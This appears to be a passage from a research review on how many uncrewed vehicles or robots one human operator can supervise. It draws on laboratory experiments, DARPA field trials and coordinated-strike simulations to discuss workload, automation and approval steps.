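The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan, but not which vehicle does them. The operator also identifies targets, approves the use of weapons, answers messages from a command centre and adds areas to search. A separate screen compares the current plan with a new one from the software. The operator can request another task, see whether it fits, and accept or reject the result. The vehicles receive new tasks only after the operator approves them.

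Thirty-one people supervised a simulated helicopter, a fixed-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft in three ten-minute missions. The software prompted them to review a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. Only nine of them consistently followed the prompts. These nine changed about 30% of the proposed plans. Cummings and colleagues compared them with one person who accepted every plan and added no search areas.

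| Measure | The nine operators compared with accepting every plan |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 s, but no clear difference at 120 s (p = 0.41) |
| Targets found | More than 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that targets stayed in track | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No clear difference (p = 0.97) |

The difference between searching and tracking makes sense given how the software planned. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the length of a search path, so the software planned only four waypoints ahead for each vehicle, and vehicles tended to search nearby. Operators could send them to remote areas or back to places worth searching again. Tracking depended on fast calculations about moving vehicles and targets, which operators could do little to improve.

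The gain of up to 50% is probably higher than a typical operator would achieve. Cummings and colleagues selected the nine operators after the experiment because they had worked with the software as instructed, and they also performed better than the other 22. A comparison that included all 31 would better indicate what to expect from an ordinary group of operators.

The nine operators were busy 44% of the time on average, not counting time spent watching the screen. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance could fall significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If all the work grew in proportion to the number of vehicles, operators would be busy 66% of the time with six vehicles and would exceed 70% with seven. If half of the work stayed constant, they would first exceed 70% with nine. These are rough extrapolations, because every mission had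 four vehicles and much of the work depended on the number of targets found.

The experiment had no condition in which operators assigned tasks to vehicles themselves. It therefore shows what a person can add to automated coordination, but not how much work the auction saves.

### When operators replan too often

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) covers the same experiment but includes the operators who did not follow the prompts. Those who ignored the prompts and made rapid changes to the plan increased their own workload and made the vehicles less effective.

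The effect of the prompts is the more secure finding, because the experimenters set the intervals between prompts and varied their order. But operators chose whether to ignore a prompt, and some may have replanned often because their mission was already going badly. Operators with negative attitudes to uncrewed aircraft also tended to perform poorly, while those with video-game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and perform better.

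Replanning too rarely also delays new tracking and attack tasks, which wait for the operator's approval while the vehicles spend their spare time searching. Cummings and colleagues think this searching explains why the person who accepted every plan covered more ground when the prompts were further apart. The vehicles coordinate in under a second, but an approval rule can delay the result by two minutes. Designers could reduce the delay by letting vehicles begin low-risk tasks without approval.

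In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let operators choose how often they were prompted. Each of 29 people supervised three 15-minute missions. Prompts initially came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and operators could turn a dial to set any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or switch the prompts off. They used the dial in 62% of missions. Even so, the median interval over a whole mission was 30 seconds when the prompts started at 30 and 45 when they started at 45, but it fell to 93 when they started at 120.

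The starting interval no longer affected workload, which Clare and colleagues take as a sign that operators had regulated their own workload. But it still affected performance. Operators found fewer targets, and tracked them for less of the time, when the starting interval was 30 seconds (p < 0.001 for both). The number of hostile targets they destroyed was highest when it was 45 seconds.

The number of replans doesn't readily explain this, because operators replanned about equally often on average whatever the starting interval (p = 0.47). The prompts may have distracted operators even when they didn't respond. Since many people stay close to the initial setting, designers should choose it carefully even if operators can change it.

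The type of human involvement may matter more than the amount. *Should we get involved?* (Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner, 2025) simulated teams of four to ten robots doing nuclear decommissioning work. At every team size, jobs finished sooner when a human collaborated with the robots and later when a human intervened. The human was also simulated, so the result depends on assumptions about how people act and how long they take.

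### Robot ability and the operator's estimate

Even when a team can safely work alone, the operator has to judge for how long. The neglect time in the fan-out formula combines the robots' ability with this judgement. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can work by itself from how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, which they call potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate gets further from the robot's ability.

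A wrong estimate in either direction can have this effect. Suppose an operator has six robots, each of which needs 10 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 50 seconds. The potential fan-out is 1 + 50/10 = 6.

| Operator's estimate | What happens | Robots active on average | Fan-out formula, using the time robots were actually left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | The operator returns too early and has time for only four robots | 4 | 4 |
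| 50 s | The operator returns just as each robot finishes | 6 | 6 |
| 80 s | The operator returns too late, and each robot stands idle for 30 s of every 90 | 4 | 9 |

The last row shows how the older formula can greatly overestimate fan-out. While an operator forgets about a robot, its recorded neglect time keeps growing and raises the calculated fan-out, even though the robot is doing nothing. Using the 50 seconds that the robot can actually work unattended avoids this error, but the formula then gives a fan-out of six in every row, which is too high whenever the operator misjudges the time.

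*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game, based on an escape room, designed to measure the two parts separately. The player sends robots to collect coloured keys and open locks, and cannot finish in time with only one robot. On each visit to a robot, the player estimates how long it will work alone. The player then sees a countdown and a projected path based on that estimate, but not the robot's real movements. The software can calculate the true time from the robot's speed and the distance it must travel. It also counts the active robots every second, so the experimenters can check a prediction against the number the player actually kept busy.

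A second version of the game is less predictable. The robots search rooms, find their way around walls and other traffic, and carry out lists of tasks. In some trials they send the player messages, for example when they have no task or cannot find a path. Because a robot may have to change its route, the software can only estimate how long the robot would have continued if the player had not stepped in.

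Across three successive experiments in the dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) found that a new model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than older models did. *Fan-Out Revisited* also found that the two most common models overestimated fan-out. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) again found the new model more accurate in a new test setting with more uncertainty. After correction for measurement error, the new model's predictions stayed bounded, while the older models' predictions could increase without limit.

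The new model has an advantage in these comparisons because it also uses the operator's estimate. For a team that does not yet exist, designers would have to guess how accurate that estimate will be. The model is therefore more useful for finding out why an existing team falls short of its potential. If operators return too early, showing them when the current tasks will end might help more than giving the robots greater endurance.

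*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to show the opposite. In its simulations, the largest team a person could manage was always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. The maximum depended on how much interaction and neglect times varied and on the order in which the operator attended to the robots. The two results may be compatible, because a simulated operator who follows a schedule need not misjudge when to return to a robot. The studies also count different things. An operator might usefully have eight robots on the team, so that one is always ready for instructions, but keep only five active at any moment.

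### What the operator gives up with larger groups

Perkins also extended the model to operators who direct robots in groups, and the extended model predicted fan-out well for both individual and group control. Perkins concludes that large teams require group control, but that it makes operators less able to see what individual robots are doing and to direct them. Johnson and colleagues call these properties observability and directability in their method for analysing dependencies.

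An operator who visits each of 24 robots for 10 seconds takes four minutes to complete a round. If the operator instead directs four groups of six for 10 seconds each, a round takes 40 seconds. But when one robot gets stuck, the average progress of a group of six falls by only a sixth, compared with half for a group of two. The operator may mistake the smaller drop for difficult ground slowing the whole group. To help the stuck robot, the operator also has to find it, separate it from the group and return it afterwards.

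The best group size therefore depends on how often individual robots need help. Suppose finding and freeing a stuck robot takes 10 seconds plus 5 seconds for every robot in its group, because the operator has to check them all. With groups of six, each rescue takes 40 seconds. With groups of two, it takes 20, but the operator has 12 groups to direct instead of four, so a round of commands takes 80 seconds longer. Larger groups are better with fewer than four rescues per round, and smaller groups are better with more. An alarm that identified the stuck robot would make larger groups more favourable.

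None of this makes the robots coordinate better with one another. In the escape-room games, the player still manages most of the dependencies between tasks, such as which keys a door needs. Perkins and colleagues plan to add more teamwork between robots and to use swarms in future versions. The experiments are good evidence about how operators divide their attention, but weaker evidence about robot teams that manage their own dependencies.

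### Work that remains with the operator

In the OPS-USERS missions, software did much of the work that makes interdependent vehicles hard to supervise. It matched vehicles to tasks, planned routes, prevented duplicated searches and worked out when to return to a target. Most of the operator's remaining work required judgement, such as identifying a target or deciding to search an area again.

The experiment left out many of the exceptions that an operator would normally handle. No vehicle could be destroyed, and the planner did not allow for uncertainty about a vehicle's condition or about whether it would complete a task. The 44% busy time therefore applies to a team in which little went wrong. If each of four vehicles had a fault every ten minutes and each fault took a minute to handle, the operator would be busy for another 40% of the time. The total would be 84%, well above the 70% level.

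Operators also have work to do when their goals change. The auction values each task by fixed priorities, so the vehicles may coordinate well on a mission that the operator no longer wants. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues studied a remedy that let operators change the OPS-USERS planner's objectives during a mission. In one condition, operators could choose only one objective at a time. In another, they could combine several with equal weight.

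When operators could combine objectives, they had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity, and they changed the settings less often. They also rated their confidence and performance highest, although mission performance did not differ significantly. Combining objectives probably helps because an operator who wants both searching and tracking can ask for both instead of switching back and forth. Clare and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which six people planned missions for several aircraft. Plans scored best on mission time and target value when the interface did not let people change the planner's priorities. But the participants had also considered risk in their own way, so a lower score did not necessarily mean a worse plan.

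Coordination can also fail. Unless messages can travel between all the vehicles, the auction cannot guarantee that no two of them take the same task. If a lost radio link splits the team in two, each half may send a vehicle to the same target. An operator who can still see both halves may have to notice and correct the duplication. In the second escape-room game, robots or other traffic sometimes block the only route, and the player has to cancel the robots' tasks and untangle the robots.

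These failures could bring back the steep growth in work that automation was meant to prevent. Suppose each pair of vehicles conflicts once an hour, and the operator needs a minute to resolve each conflict. Ten vehicles form 45 pairs, so conflicts take up 45 minutes of every hour. With 11 vehicles they take 55 minutes, and with 12 they take more than an hour. Software that halved the rate of conflict would raise the limit only from 11 vehicles to 16. If the vehicles formed a ring and each could conflict only with its two neighbours, the limit would be 60, and halving the rate would double it to 120. To estimate span of control for self-coordinating teams, experimenters therefore need to record how often self-coordination fails at each team size, as well as how many commands it saves.

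## Field trials with robot teams and large swarms

Field trials test whether vehicles can still coordinate themselves when radio links fail, batteries run down and wind blows drones off course. Two programmes run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) supply most of the evidence. In OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), two teams sent swarms of small, cheap air and ground vehicles into mock towns to find and secure targets. In the Subterranean Challenge, teams used smaller groups of more capable robots to search tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for hidden objects.

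### One commander and about 100 vehicles

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answer yes, based mainly on the final OFFSET exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Their team, led by Raytheon BBN, had two swarm commanders who usually took turns. The commander could not see the real vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town.

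The commander gave orders as tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. For each tactic, the commander could pick individual vehicles or a labelled group, or let a central program select suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles then planned their own routes, and when a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task. The team also prepared a plan of many tactics before each mission, and the commander could start a whole phase of it with one action. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

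The figure of 100 depends on what is counted. On 16 November, with visitors watching, the team put 91 real vehicles in the launch area and prepared eight tactics meant to send them all out at once. In the first 35 minutes, 74 different real vehicles took part, many more than once. The number active at any moment was often much lower because mock hazards soon disabled many vehicles. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles. Adams and colleagues count 103 different vehicles deployed, so at least 73 must have been real.

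The next day, the commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out tactics at the same time, all of them simulated. Simulated vehicles made less work for a commander because they carried out tactics automatically and could not block one another, as real ones often did after a mass launch. The team put out its largest number of real vehicles, 140, on 18 November, when both commanders worked together. They deployed 110 of the 190 real and simulated vehicles available.

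### What overloaded the commanders

To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined these readings into an overall workload score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and only 377 of 12,181 scores, about 3%, were that high. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, averaging 33 out of 100.

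The measure is weakest on visual workload, which might be where a large swarm is most demanding. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. A commander struggling to follow 80 vehicles would therefore get the same visual score as one watching two. The noise meter also failed for much of the exercise. Stress, on the other hand, probably made some scores too high, since it affects heart rate and breathing.

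The 3% is also an average over shifts with very different swarms. The table shows six of the 12 shifts, with the commanders labelled A and B.

| Shift | Commander | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | A | About 90 real, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November | B | 91 real, 30 simulated added later | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | B | Up to 118 real and 125 simulated | 6.1% |
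| 18 November, 10:00 | B | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | A (working with B) | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% |

Commander A reached overload far more often with 26 simulated vehicles than with about 90 real ones. The two shifts are not perfectly comparable, because the team had no voice recordings for 11 November and used an average instead. Still, the number of vehicles alone does not explain the differences.

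Faults and interruptions explain more of the overload. The longest overload lasted four and a quarter minutes and occurred while commander B was trying to issue orders through a failing system with only 30 simulated vehicles. On 16 November, 16% of workload estimates indicated overload while the visitors watched, and about 5% did after most of them had left. B reported high stress during the visit and started freeing blocked vehicles instead of waiting for them to free themselves.

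Both commanders said that picking individual vehicles added to their workload. Commander A felt "red lined" when the automatic selection could not be trusted to keep real and simulated vehicles apart, because launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. When the commanders had to choose each vehicle themselves, they lost the benefit of group commands, and their workload again depended on the number of vehicles.

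A few targets required several vehicles to act on them simultaneously, so those vehicles depended on one another. B said that manoeuvring ground robots into exactly the right position added to the workload, and that precision mattered most for these targets. On the last shift, B tried to send five drones to one of these targets, but only one took off. The exercise therefore gives little reason to think that one person could direct many such groups at once.

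Adding a second commander also had mixed effects. A and B divided their part of the town between them. A found the work easier, but B found it harder because it involved more talking and working out whose orders had caused events near the boundary. Only A wore the sensors, so the zero in the table applies only to A.

### A crew around the operator

In the 174-vehicle experiment, which was part of the same exercise, the operator of the other OFFSET team, from Northrop Grumman, had a good deal of help. Taranta and colleagues describe four main roles:

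- **The swarm commander** set the objectives and decided how to change the plan.
- **The swarm operator** turned the plan into tactics and gave all the group orders.
- **The health engineer** watched the network and the condition of individual vehicles, and fixed faults remotely.
- **The field operations officer** managed launches, recovery, repairs and safety, with eight or nine support staff.

The team settled on this division over several exercises, based on how much one person could handle. It separates the work that grows with the number of vehicles, O(n), from the work of directing groups. The health engineer and the field staff did most of the O(n) work, so the operator's supervision of 174 vehicles does not show that one person could supervise that many while also dealing with each vehicle's faults.

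Group commands saved the operator much work. In one mission, the operator sent out all the available vehicles using nine tactics and 14 sketched areas, routes and other markings. Fixed-wing aircraft scanned the town first, three groups of quadcopters followed a minute later, and ground robots set off a minute after that. The operator also had to draw no-go zones around trees that were missing from the map.

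The mission became harder to direct when it required more than scouting. The ground robots could not steer accurately enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly took part in the first phase, deployment and surveillance. Hardware errors and gaps in the automation sometimes left the operator with no useful group order to give, and vehicles stood idle. When vehicles failed at a task, others had to take over or the commander had to rethink the plan. Taranta and colleagues judged that the operator kept sufficient situational awareness. They did not measure workload, but they proposed a later user study.

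### An assistant that took over the checklist

The Subterranean Challenge limited outside help more strictly. Only one person could direct the robots, and the crew who set them up had no access to the robots' data or controls. In an earlier round, a crew member on the team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory coordinated the launch by following paper checklists and telling the operator what to do. After the organisers cut the number of people allowed in the staging area from ten to five, the team wanted software to take over this job. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting assistant, Copilot.

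The first version of Copilot displayed tasks in a scrolling list, with the four most urgent at the top. The list grew in proportion to the number of robots and became unwieldy, especially when the operator had to postpone a task and do others out of order. The operator no longer had to remember the tasks but still had to start most of them, carry out parts by hand and confirm the results.

The improved version performed many of the steps itself, retried those that failed and updated the schedule as conditions changed. It showed each robot's tasks next to that robot's status. A mission with four robots still had about 60 tasks during set-up and launch, or 15 per robot, but fewer of them needed the operator.

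In one run of the final event, the team launched six robots in five and a half minutes. In the earlier round, launching each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes on average. At that rate, launching six would have taken over half of an hour-long mission. The team had also redesigned the whole interface and gained another year of experience, so the faster launch cannot be attributed to Copilot alone. Kaufmann and colleagues did not measure workload.

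The team normally used four to six robots in the competition, although it had tested up to 11. It preferred six partly because more robots could have overloaded the radio network when they returned with data, so this number does not measure how many the operator could supervise.

The new interface was also designed to cut the time needed to review a possible find from about 90 seconds to 15. The team used the time saved to have the operator check nearly six times as many reports in the same total time. Operators in Wang and colleagues' laboratory search had also used automation to search more thoroughly.

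### Searching with and without an operator's directions

Robots in the Subterranean Challenge could explore without directions, which let researchers test how much an operator helped. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, analysed 16 missions. Four were earlier runs in caves, and the other 12 formed a controlled experiment on three outdoor courses. Two expert operators each searched every course for 16 objects in 30 minutes, first directing the robots, then only watching them and confirming what they found. The operators had three robots, or four in one pair of missions. The robots shared maps and bid for tasks, and any robot could finish exploring an area that another had left.

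| Course and operator | Objects found with directions | Objects found without directions |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator (four robots) | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects found after time ran out. With directions, the robots also covered about 11% more ground and travelled about 14% further.

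Seven of the 11 extra objects came from a single pair of missions. In that pair, the operator helped the robots through a narrow gap to the rest of the course, which they could not get through when working alone. A safety observer also stopped one of the robots after it caught on fencing. In three of the other five pairs, the robots found as many objects alone as with directions. An operator was therefore most useful when a team would otherwise have got stuck, and added little to the score on an ordinary run.

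Operators reported higher mental demand, time pressure and effort when they could intervene, although they steered robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. For 70% of the mission time, the robots worked automatically under the operator's guidance, for example by exploring a priority area first. Operators took 101 seconds to submit a find after reviewing a report when they were directing the robots, compared with 31 seconds when they only watched. The order of the runs may explain part of this difference, because operators had already seen each course by the time they watched the robots search it alone.

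In interviews, one operator said the hardest decision was where to send the legged and tracked robots, and described the rest as fairly standard. The legged robots were fast and good at exploring side passages, but could not get up if they fell. Sending a second robot after one of them provided a backup but left another area unsearched. With three robots and two directions to explore, the operator first sent two robots one way, then changed the plan and sent one back to the tunnel.

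Such decisions make the robots interdependent even when each can move without help, because the best place for each robot depends on where the others are. Coordination demand calculated from a log of commands would miss most of this decision-making.

One operator put the limit at four robots for a half-hour search of a course that size. Another comment was that more robots might get in each other's way. These limits depend on the available space as well as the operator's attention, and operators thought a larger course with more branches would justify more robots.

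### What a vehicle-to-operator ratio counts

Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* describes the OFFSET research as showing that one person can supervise more than 100 robots. The OFFSET and Subterranean Challenge trials counted different things, so comparing this figure with the Subterranean Challenge's four to six robots does not establish that the span of control was about 20 times larger.

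| Trial | Vehicles | People giving commands | Other people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon BBN team, 16 November | 103 used over the shift, including simulated ones | 1 | A team leader, a dispatcher operator, safety spotters and battery changers |
| Raytheon BBN team, 18 November | 110 used over the shift, including simulated ones | 2 | Similar |
| Northrop Grumman team | 174 in use at once | 1 | A commander, a health engineer, a field officer and 8–9 support staff |
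| Jet Propulsion Laboratory team | Usually 4–6 | 1 | A set-up crew of four, without access to the controls |
| Robinson and colleagues | 3 or 4 | 1 | A safety observer for each robot |

The number of vehicles used over a shift can be much higher than the number active at once. If a commander keeps 40 drones in the air and replaces each once, 80 take part, but the commander never supervises more than 40 at a time. The demand on the commander's attention depends on the number active at once, although each replacement may add work if the software does not handle it.

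Vehicles may work at the same time without cooperating much. The OFFSET swarms spent much of their time surveying separate buildings and areas, and planners kept groups apart to prevent collisions. The vehicles' cooperation was mostly loose and came from sharing airspace. Supervising 100 such vehicles is impressive, but it is not evidence that one person could supervise 100 vehicles that had to synchronise their actions.

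The ratio also depends on who is counted as crew. Northrop Grumman's 174 vehicles work out to 58 per person if only the operator, commander and health engineer are counted, but about 14 if the field officer and support staff are included. The lower figure is too pessimistic for a mature system, since much of the field work came from short battery lives and the safety rules of an experiment. But that work can be considerable. If 81 drones flew continuously on 15-minute batteries, the crew would have to change more than five batteries a minute.

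Even safety observers who give no commands can reduce an operator's load. One operator in Robinson and colleagues' study said that knowing others were watching for danger took away some of the worry. Without observers, an operator would have to watch for those dangers too, and might manage fewer robots. A fair comparison would need the number of vehicles active each minute, the number that depended on one another, and the time everyone spent directing, monitoring and rescuing them.

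### Comparison with the laboratory

In the field trials, as in the laboratory experiments, one person could direct far more vehicles with group commands than by controlling each vehicle individually. Operators were also valuable on difficult courses, which is consistent with the laboratory swarm experiment, where people did better than a simple program only in complex environments.

Lost radio links, blocked vehicles and unreliable position data, which simulations such as the OPS-USERS missions leave out, created much of the work in the field trials. They could overload a commander even when hardly any vehicles were moving. One operator can therefore probably supervise fewer real vehicles than reliable simulated ones, unless other people handle the faults.

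None of these trials measured how the operator's work grows with team size. The closest comparison comes from Robinson and colleagues' first course, where teams with directions found 15 objects using three robots and 16 using four, while teams without directions found 15 and 13. Each figure comes from one run, and the operator changed along with the number of robots, so the differences could easily be chance. The course had only 16 objects, so a fourth robot could add at most one to the 15 found with three.

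## Coordinated strikes in simulation, demonstration and combat

Only a few targets in the OFFSET exercises required several vehicles to act at the same moment, but the whole mission may depend on this in a coordinated strike. Synchronising an attack is O(>n) work in Sycara and Lewis's scheme, meaning that the operator's effort grows faster than the number of aircraft, because the operator has to fit each aircraft's waypoints to all the others'. This is not true of marking out a search area or setting each aircraft's waypoints separately. The amount of extra work depends on how many plans have to change when something goes wrong with one aircraft.

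### How one delay spreads

When vehicles must arrive together, the slowest determines when they can all arrive. If four aircraft are due at the same moment and one loses a minute that it cannot make up, the operator has to slow the other three. If the vehicles must act in a fixed order, such as searching, attacking and then checking the result, a delay affects only those that come later. In a sequence of four, that ranges from three vehicles if the first is delayed to none if the last is, for an average of 1.5, half as many as when all four must arrive together.

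Vehicles usually need only loose cooperation to avoid taking the same target, because each one just has to know which targets the others have claimed. A delay can still affect more than one vehicle. If a partner takes over a late vehicle's target, it may leave its own target uncovered, and the operator then has to find another vehicle for it.

A strike may also require someone to assess the result of one attack before ordering another. Until the assessment is done, nobody knows whether the next vehicle is needed, so the operator has to hold it back, or give it other work and perhaps recall it. Part of the wait is the time a person takes to study the pictures, which faster vehicles would not shorten.

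An operator's workload depends as much on how they handle delays as on how many occur. Suppose that each of n aircraft is delayed once, at different moments, and that changing one plan takes 5 seconds. An operator who resets the other aircraft's arrival times after each delay makes n × (n − 1) changes, which is 12 changes (one minute of work) for four aircraft and 56 (nearly five minutes) for eight. An operator who waits until all the delays are known, then moves the other aircraft to the latest arrival time, makes only three changes for four aircraft and seven for eight. With waiting, the work grows linearly with the size of the group, but the operator has less time to make the changes and has to guess when the last delay has happened. Software that recalculates every arrival time automatically would remove most of this work under either policy.

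### Search munitions that share their work

Much of the early research concerned the wide-area search munition, which *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (Lewis, Sycara and Scerri, 2009) describes as a cross between an uncrewed aircraft and a munition. The earliest design, the low-cost autonomous attack system, could fly for up to 30 minutes and recognise possible targets with a laser sensor. Each munition worked alone, following a preset search pattern until it found a target or ran out of fuel, so an operator had nothing to coordinate after launch, even with many in the air.

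Later researchers wanted the munitions to work as a team. The Air Force sponsors of the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cooperative Attack Munition Real Time Assessment* project envisioned a small number of operators in charge of hundreds or even thousands of munitions. *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions* (Scerri, Liao and colleagues, 2004) describes a simulation in which 200 munitions cooperated to find and destroy ground targets in support of a crewed aircraft. Software acting for each munition started plans, shared information and assigned roles. The simulation is evidence that software could coordinate 200 munitions, but it does not show how many a person could supervise.

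It is also doubtful that this kind of coordination can scale to thousands of vehicles, because of the communication it needs. Sycara and Lewis cite work in which small subteams could form and coordinate within a very large population, but the whole population could not coordinate. That may be enough for strikes in which each target needs only a few munitions. An operator would still be needed whenever two subteams needed the same munition or had to act together.

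### Four, eight and sixteen munitions

*Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009) reports a US Air Force Research Laboratory experiment in which twelve men each directed teams of 4, 8 and 16 simulated munitions on a FalconView map. They tried to hit all the high-priority targets as close to simultaneously as possible. The experiment comes closer than any of the box-pushing or formation studies to measuring how an operator's work grows when vehicles must act together.

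In the manual mode, participants assigned a munition to each target and authorised each attack separately, and the munition then flew straight to its target. In the cooperative mode, software coordinated the attacks. No munition attacked until the participant had authorised the whole set, and some then took longer routes so that all would arrive together. In both modes, participants identified the targets and judged their priority. Each participant completed nine trials with every combination of mode and team size.

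| Average | Mode | 4 munitions | 8 munitions | 16 munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | Manual | 39 s | 61 s | 105 s |
| Planning time | Cooperative | 22 s | 36 s | 70 s |
| Spread of attack times (standard deviation) | Manual | 10.2 s | 17.6 s | 27.4 s |
| Spread of attack times (standard deviation) | Cooperative | 2.2 s | 1.5 s | 9.1 s |
| Authorisation to last attack | Manual | 63 s | 66 s | 75 s |
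| Authorisation to last attack | Cooperative | 117 s | 125 s | 148 s |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | Manual | 29 | 39 | 51 |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | Cooperative | 14 | 15 | 21 |

Participants hit about the same number of targets in both modes, with only two false alarms in the whole experiment. They therefore had little trouble choosing targets, even with 16 munitions under manual control, but they had difficulty with timing. They reported a lower workload with 16 munitions in the cooperative mode than with four in the manual mode.

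Manual planning time grew roughly linearly with the number of munitions. Each additional munition, with its target, added about 5.5 seconds, both between four and eight munitions and between eight and 16. This does not contradict the prediction that synchronising an attack is O(>n) work, because the manual mode gave participants few means of synchronising anything. They could not set waypoints or arrival times, and some asked for these features afterwards. Instead, they assigned munitions one after another, which is O(n) work, and the lack of synchronisation affected the results rather than the planning time.

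A rough calculation supports this reading. If an operator authorised one attack every 5.5 seconds and every flight took equally long, the standard deviation of the attack times would be about 6, 13 and 25 seconds for the three team sizes. The measured values were 10, 18 and 27 seconds. Most of the spread with 16 munitions could therefore have come from sending them off one at a time. Waypoints and timing controls might have helped operators time the attacks better, but planning would have taken longer, and planning time might have risen more steeply with team size.

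Planning time also grew in the cooperative mode, by about 4 seconds for each additional munition and target. The software handled the timing, but the operator still had to deal with every target, so automation removed the O(>n) part of the job and left an O(n) part. Attacks took 34 to 38 seconds longer in the cooperative mode, including planning and flight, because munitions with short flights had to take detours.

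The number of munitions one person could supervise in this task depended on the measure of success. If only hits counted, one person could manage 16 munitions in either mode. If the standard deviation of attack times had to stay within about 10 seconds, the limit was roughly four munitions by hand and at least 16 with cooperative software. Participants seem to have underestimated the difference between the modes for small teams of munitions. They rated their ability to attack simultaneously with four munitions at 4.17 out of 5 in the manual mode and 4.83 in the cooperative mode, although their manual attacks were more than four times as spread out in time. With 16 munitions, the manual rating fell to 1.50.

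The number of targets rose with the number of munitions, so either could have caused the added work, which weakens the experiment as evidence for the growth curve. The targets also stood closer together in the trials with eight munitions than in those with four, which may be why the cooperative software timed its attacks best with eight. Participants always tried to attack simultaneously, so the experiment did not compare these attacks with ones in which the munitions could arrive at any time. Carretta and colleagues suggest testing more team sizes, starting from one, and varying how tightly the targets cluster.

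### A timetable for four drones

Operators may also struggle when they can see and change every schedule. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), each operator supervised four simulated drones that flew mostly by themselves and had to destroy a set list of targets within a limited time. The experiment compared four levels of decision support, each with frequent and infrequent changes to the plan.

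One level of automation predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to reduce the load. Mitchell and colleagues expected it to help, but it produced the worst performance. Operators saw the predictions on a timeline and were overwhelmed because they tried to improve the schedules of all four drones at once instead of fixing the next few minutes. The schedules competed for one person's time, so this problem could arise even if no drone depended on another. Operators would probably be more tempted to rework the whole plan in a synchronised strike, where changing one drone's arrival time affects the others. Showing them only the changes that a particular delay requires might be safer than showing every possible conflict.

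The most automated level, in which the software acted unless the operator objected, gave the best results on several measures, but drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. Removing approvals saved time in this experiment and is an obvious way to let one operator supervise more vehicles, but approvals exist to prevent such mistakes. A vehicle count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which decisions the operator had to approve and how many mistakes occurred.

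Most of the drones' waiting time came from operators failing to notice that a drone needed them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the need to keep track of events will limit how many vehicles anyone can supervise. Automatic timing would not remove that limit, because the operator would still have to notice when the plan no longer suited the situation.

### Two hunters and a killer

*Technologies for Small UAS Engagement of Moving Targets* (2012) describes a flight demonstration by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in which aircraft had to act in a set order. Two small "hunter" aircraft searched for a hostile vehicle, and a "killer" aircraft then engaged it. The hunters exchanged information by radio and arranged their search between themselves. The killer did not carry the coordination software and received its flight commands from elsewhere.

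In this concept, a local commander set the objectives and priorities, and each hunter decided how best to pursue them. When a hunter found a target, the operator selected it on the screen with a cursor, according to *Technologies for Small UAS Engagement of Moving Targets*. The two hunters thus cooperated loosely without the operator's help, but the killer depended on a hunter to find the target and on the operator to select it.

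The demonstration used only three aircraft, too few to show how quickly such decisions would pile up in a larger group. Suppose each hunter finds something once a minute and the operator needs 15 seconds to examine and accept or reject it. Four hunters would take all of the operator's time. With a fifth, reports would arrive faster than the operator could judge them, and the killers would wait longer for each decision. More accurate sensors, which send fewer doubtful reports, would then raise the span of control more than better coordination among the hunters would.

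### Ukraine's swarm software

By 2026, developers were describing the use of coordinated drones in combat as routine. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, an average of more than 100 a day. Many took place under electronic jamming or without satellite navigation, conditions that most laboratory studies leave out.

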